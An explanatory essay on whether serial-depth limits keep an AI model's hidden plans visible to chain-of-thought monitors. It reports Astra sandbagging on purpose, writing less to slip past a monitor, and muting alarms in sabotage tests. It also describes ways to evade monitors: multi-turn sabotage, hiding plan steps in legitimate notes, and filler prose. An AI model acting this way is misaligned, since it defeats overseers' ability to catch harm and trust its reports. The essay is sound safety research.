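A model may have learned a plan in training and could follow it without working it out, just as a chess player can play 15 moves of a memorised opening without calculating any of them. The plan might have come from a deeper model. Sheffield and colleagues worry that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, could pass on skills that the shallower model couldn't have developed by itself. They want companies to disclose any distillation from models with high hidden depth.

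Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also studied planners who can't fully observe which state they are in, and found that even unlimited preparation most likely wouldn't let such a planner follow the best plan efficiently. A model that wants to misbehave only when nobody is watching has a similar problem, since it often can't tell whether anyone is. But the result applies equally to written and hidden reasoning, so it doesn't make hidden plans any less likely than open ones. A crude rule such as "behave well whenever this might be a test" also takes hardly any planning, even if it is far from the best policy.

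Other plans need parallel width rather than serial depth. A model trying to weaken a program could compare, in parallel, hundreds of places to add a flaw and pick the least conspicuous. This choice might take only a few layers, and filler tokens could improve it. Opus 4.5 has already used filler to follow a simple hidden rule about its answers while solving the problem it was given.

A plan can also unfold in short steps over many turns. Suppose a model working on a company's software disables a safety check because it is in the way. Weeks later, another copy of the model finds the check off and exploits this. Neither copy had to plan more than a step ahead or share a plan with the other. They have the same tendencies because they have the same weights, and the software stays changed between them. The long chain of steps still passes through tokens, as the depth limit requires, but these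 are the tokens of ordinary actions, which a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss.

OpenAI found something like this when it instructed Astra to attack a decoy target and used a monitor that could read only the chain of thought. When nobody mentioned monitoring to Astra, the monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, it wrote much less, and some successful attacks contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. A second monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

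Korbak and colleagues concede that not every dangerous action requires much reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. A model that already controls something important may do serious harm with a single bad decision.

### Whether long chains will keep passing through text

The second premise holds for standard transformers but fails for designs that carry activations from one token to the next. Korbak and colleagues warned about such designs in 2025.

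A year later, reports that Astra uses looped layers caused alarm. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses some looping. If Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth covers the whole text, long chains of reasoning still have to pass through tokens.

Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about what other companies would do next. Looping saves money, as some studies found that looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Hiding part of a model's reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on that reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI stopped there, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide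 standard.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post from September 2026, argues that companies are unlikely to keep serial depth low if higher depth works better, because a company that gives up legible reasoning gets all of the commercial benefit but bears only part of the risk. Sheffield and colleagues project that hidden depth will grow slowly, but they assume standard transformers, so whether their projection holds depends on what companies choose to build.

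### What readable text can leave out

Even if every long chain of reasoning passes through text, someone still has to recognise the plan in it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility and coverage. Roughly, a chain of thought is legible if people can follow it, and it has good coverage if it includes the reasoning behind the answer. The depth limit guarantees neither, because it only means that the model must write down some information that it later uses.

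A model's written reasoning is legible mostly because pretraining teaches the model to use words as people do. Further training can weaken this legibility. Korbak and colleagues note that heavy reinforcement learning on final answers may let the text drift from clear English. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. A model could also, in principle, give ordinary words a private meaning, though OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra does.

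Coverage is harder to guarantee. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares a model's chain of thought to the notebook of someone who is plotting a revolution and knows the secret police will read it. The plotter can still write down train times, but not the plot itself.

The depth limit applies to each stretch between useful tokens, so it doesn't cap the length of the whole plan. Suppose a plan takes 200 dependent steps, and 190 of them produce facts that the model also needs for its assigned work, such as when a backup runs. The model can write those facts down openly and use them for both purposes. Only the other ten steps have to stay hidden, and if they are spread throughout the plan, no hidden stretch needs to be more than a few steps long.

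To test whether a model can hide longer reasoning, OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a software task with a secret maths problem. The models had to hide the answer in their code without alerting a monitor. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Neither model solved them unnoticed. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra maths.

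This is good evidence for the depth argument, because the tasks seemed to need a chain of thought and the model couldn't disguise it. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to harmful tasks that don't need a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that maths is an easy case for the monitor, because nobody can do hard maths without writing it down and the monitor was already looking for it. But a harmful plan can share most of its steps with legitimate work, in which case there may be no irrelevant reasoning to find.

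### How Astra became harder to monitor

In ordinary use, Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because they are shorter and less informative. OpenAI reports that the difference largely disappears when Astra writes more, but some of it remains in a few tests, including one on destructive actions.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one case, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer.

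That description is filler in the strict sense because it carries no information about the question. It shows how filler could look like ordinary prose, as Pfau and colleagues feared. But recalling a name takes very little serial depth, and we don't know whether the extra positions helped.

Deliberately doing badly on a test also takes little serial computation, because a model that knows the right option only has to pick another one. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had got wrong on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model secretly underperformed.

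These tests mostly measure what the model can do when someone asks it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules overall, but that judgement is harder to check when the model's reasoning reveals less.

OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline mainly to the model's greater intelligence. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he and his colleagues don't attribute it to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He found that, across a few generations of models, those better at solving problems without a chain of thought also have more control over their chain of thought. Pachocki also points to training that increasingly mixes reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, because developers have to supervise those messages.

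*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes these explanations but doubts that they are complete. Based on Astra's general abilities, the post would have predicted a horizon of five to nine minutes without a chain of thought, rather than about 30. It suggests that looping may have contributed more than OpenAI believes, or that the company accidentally put training pressure on the chain of thought. The evidence that would settle this isn't public.

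The cause matters because companies can reverse a change in architecture or training. If Astra is harder to monitor simply because it is more capable, other companies' models will probably become harder to monitor too, including standard transformers with no extra layers. A more capable model may accomplish more in each layer, so the same depth limit would allow longer hidden plans.

### Which hidden plans the limit makes unlikely

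The depth limit rules out some hidden plans in a standard transformer and has little bearing on others:

| Kind of hidden plan | Does the depth limit prevent it? | What might still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new plan with hundreds of dependent steps, worked out entirely in activations | Yes, unless the steps have a parallel shortcut | Not needed if the limit holds |
| A long plan built on harmless-looking notes | No, it only forces the model to write the notes | Comparing the notes with the model's actions |
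| A new plan with a handful of steps | Often not, and less so as models improve | Tests without a chain of thought, which show what is possible |
| Choosing the best of many options | No, and filler may help | Inspecting the result |
| A strategy learned in training | No | Testing the model in many different situations |
| Short steps over many turns | No | Monitoring actions over long periods |
| Doing badly on purpose | No | Inconsistent results across related tests |

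Long's reading fits the first row, and Pfau and colleagues' concern fits most of the others. Filler makes little difference to either, because it can't turn a short hidden plan into a long one, and a model can carry out most of the simpler plans without it.

The limit gives more protection when a hidden plan has to be more elaborate. Astra could sometimes get past a monitor that reads only the chain of thought by writing less. To get past one that also sees its actions, it has to find a harmful action that looks legitimate in context, which usually takes more reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, the most sensitive monitor with access to both missed almost nothing, although Astra sometimes kept the company's regular monitoring system from raising its most urgent alarm. Each additional check gives a model more to work out in advance, which makes the whole plan less likely to fit into a single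 forward pass.
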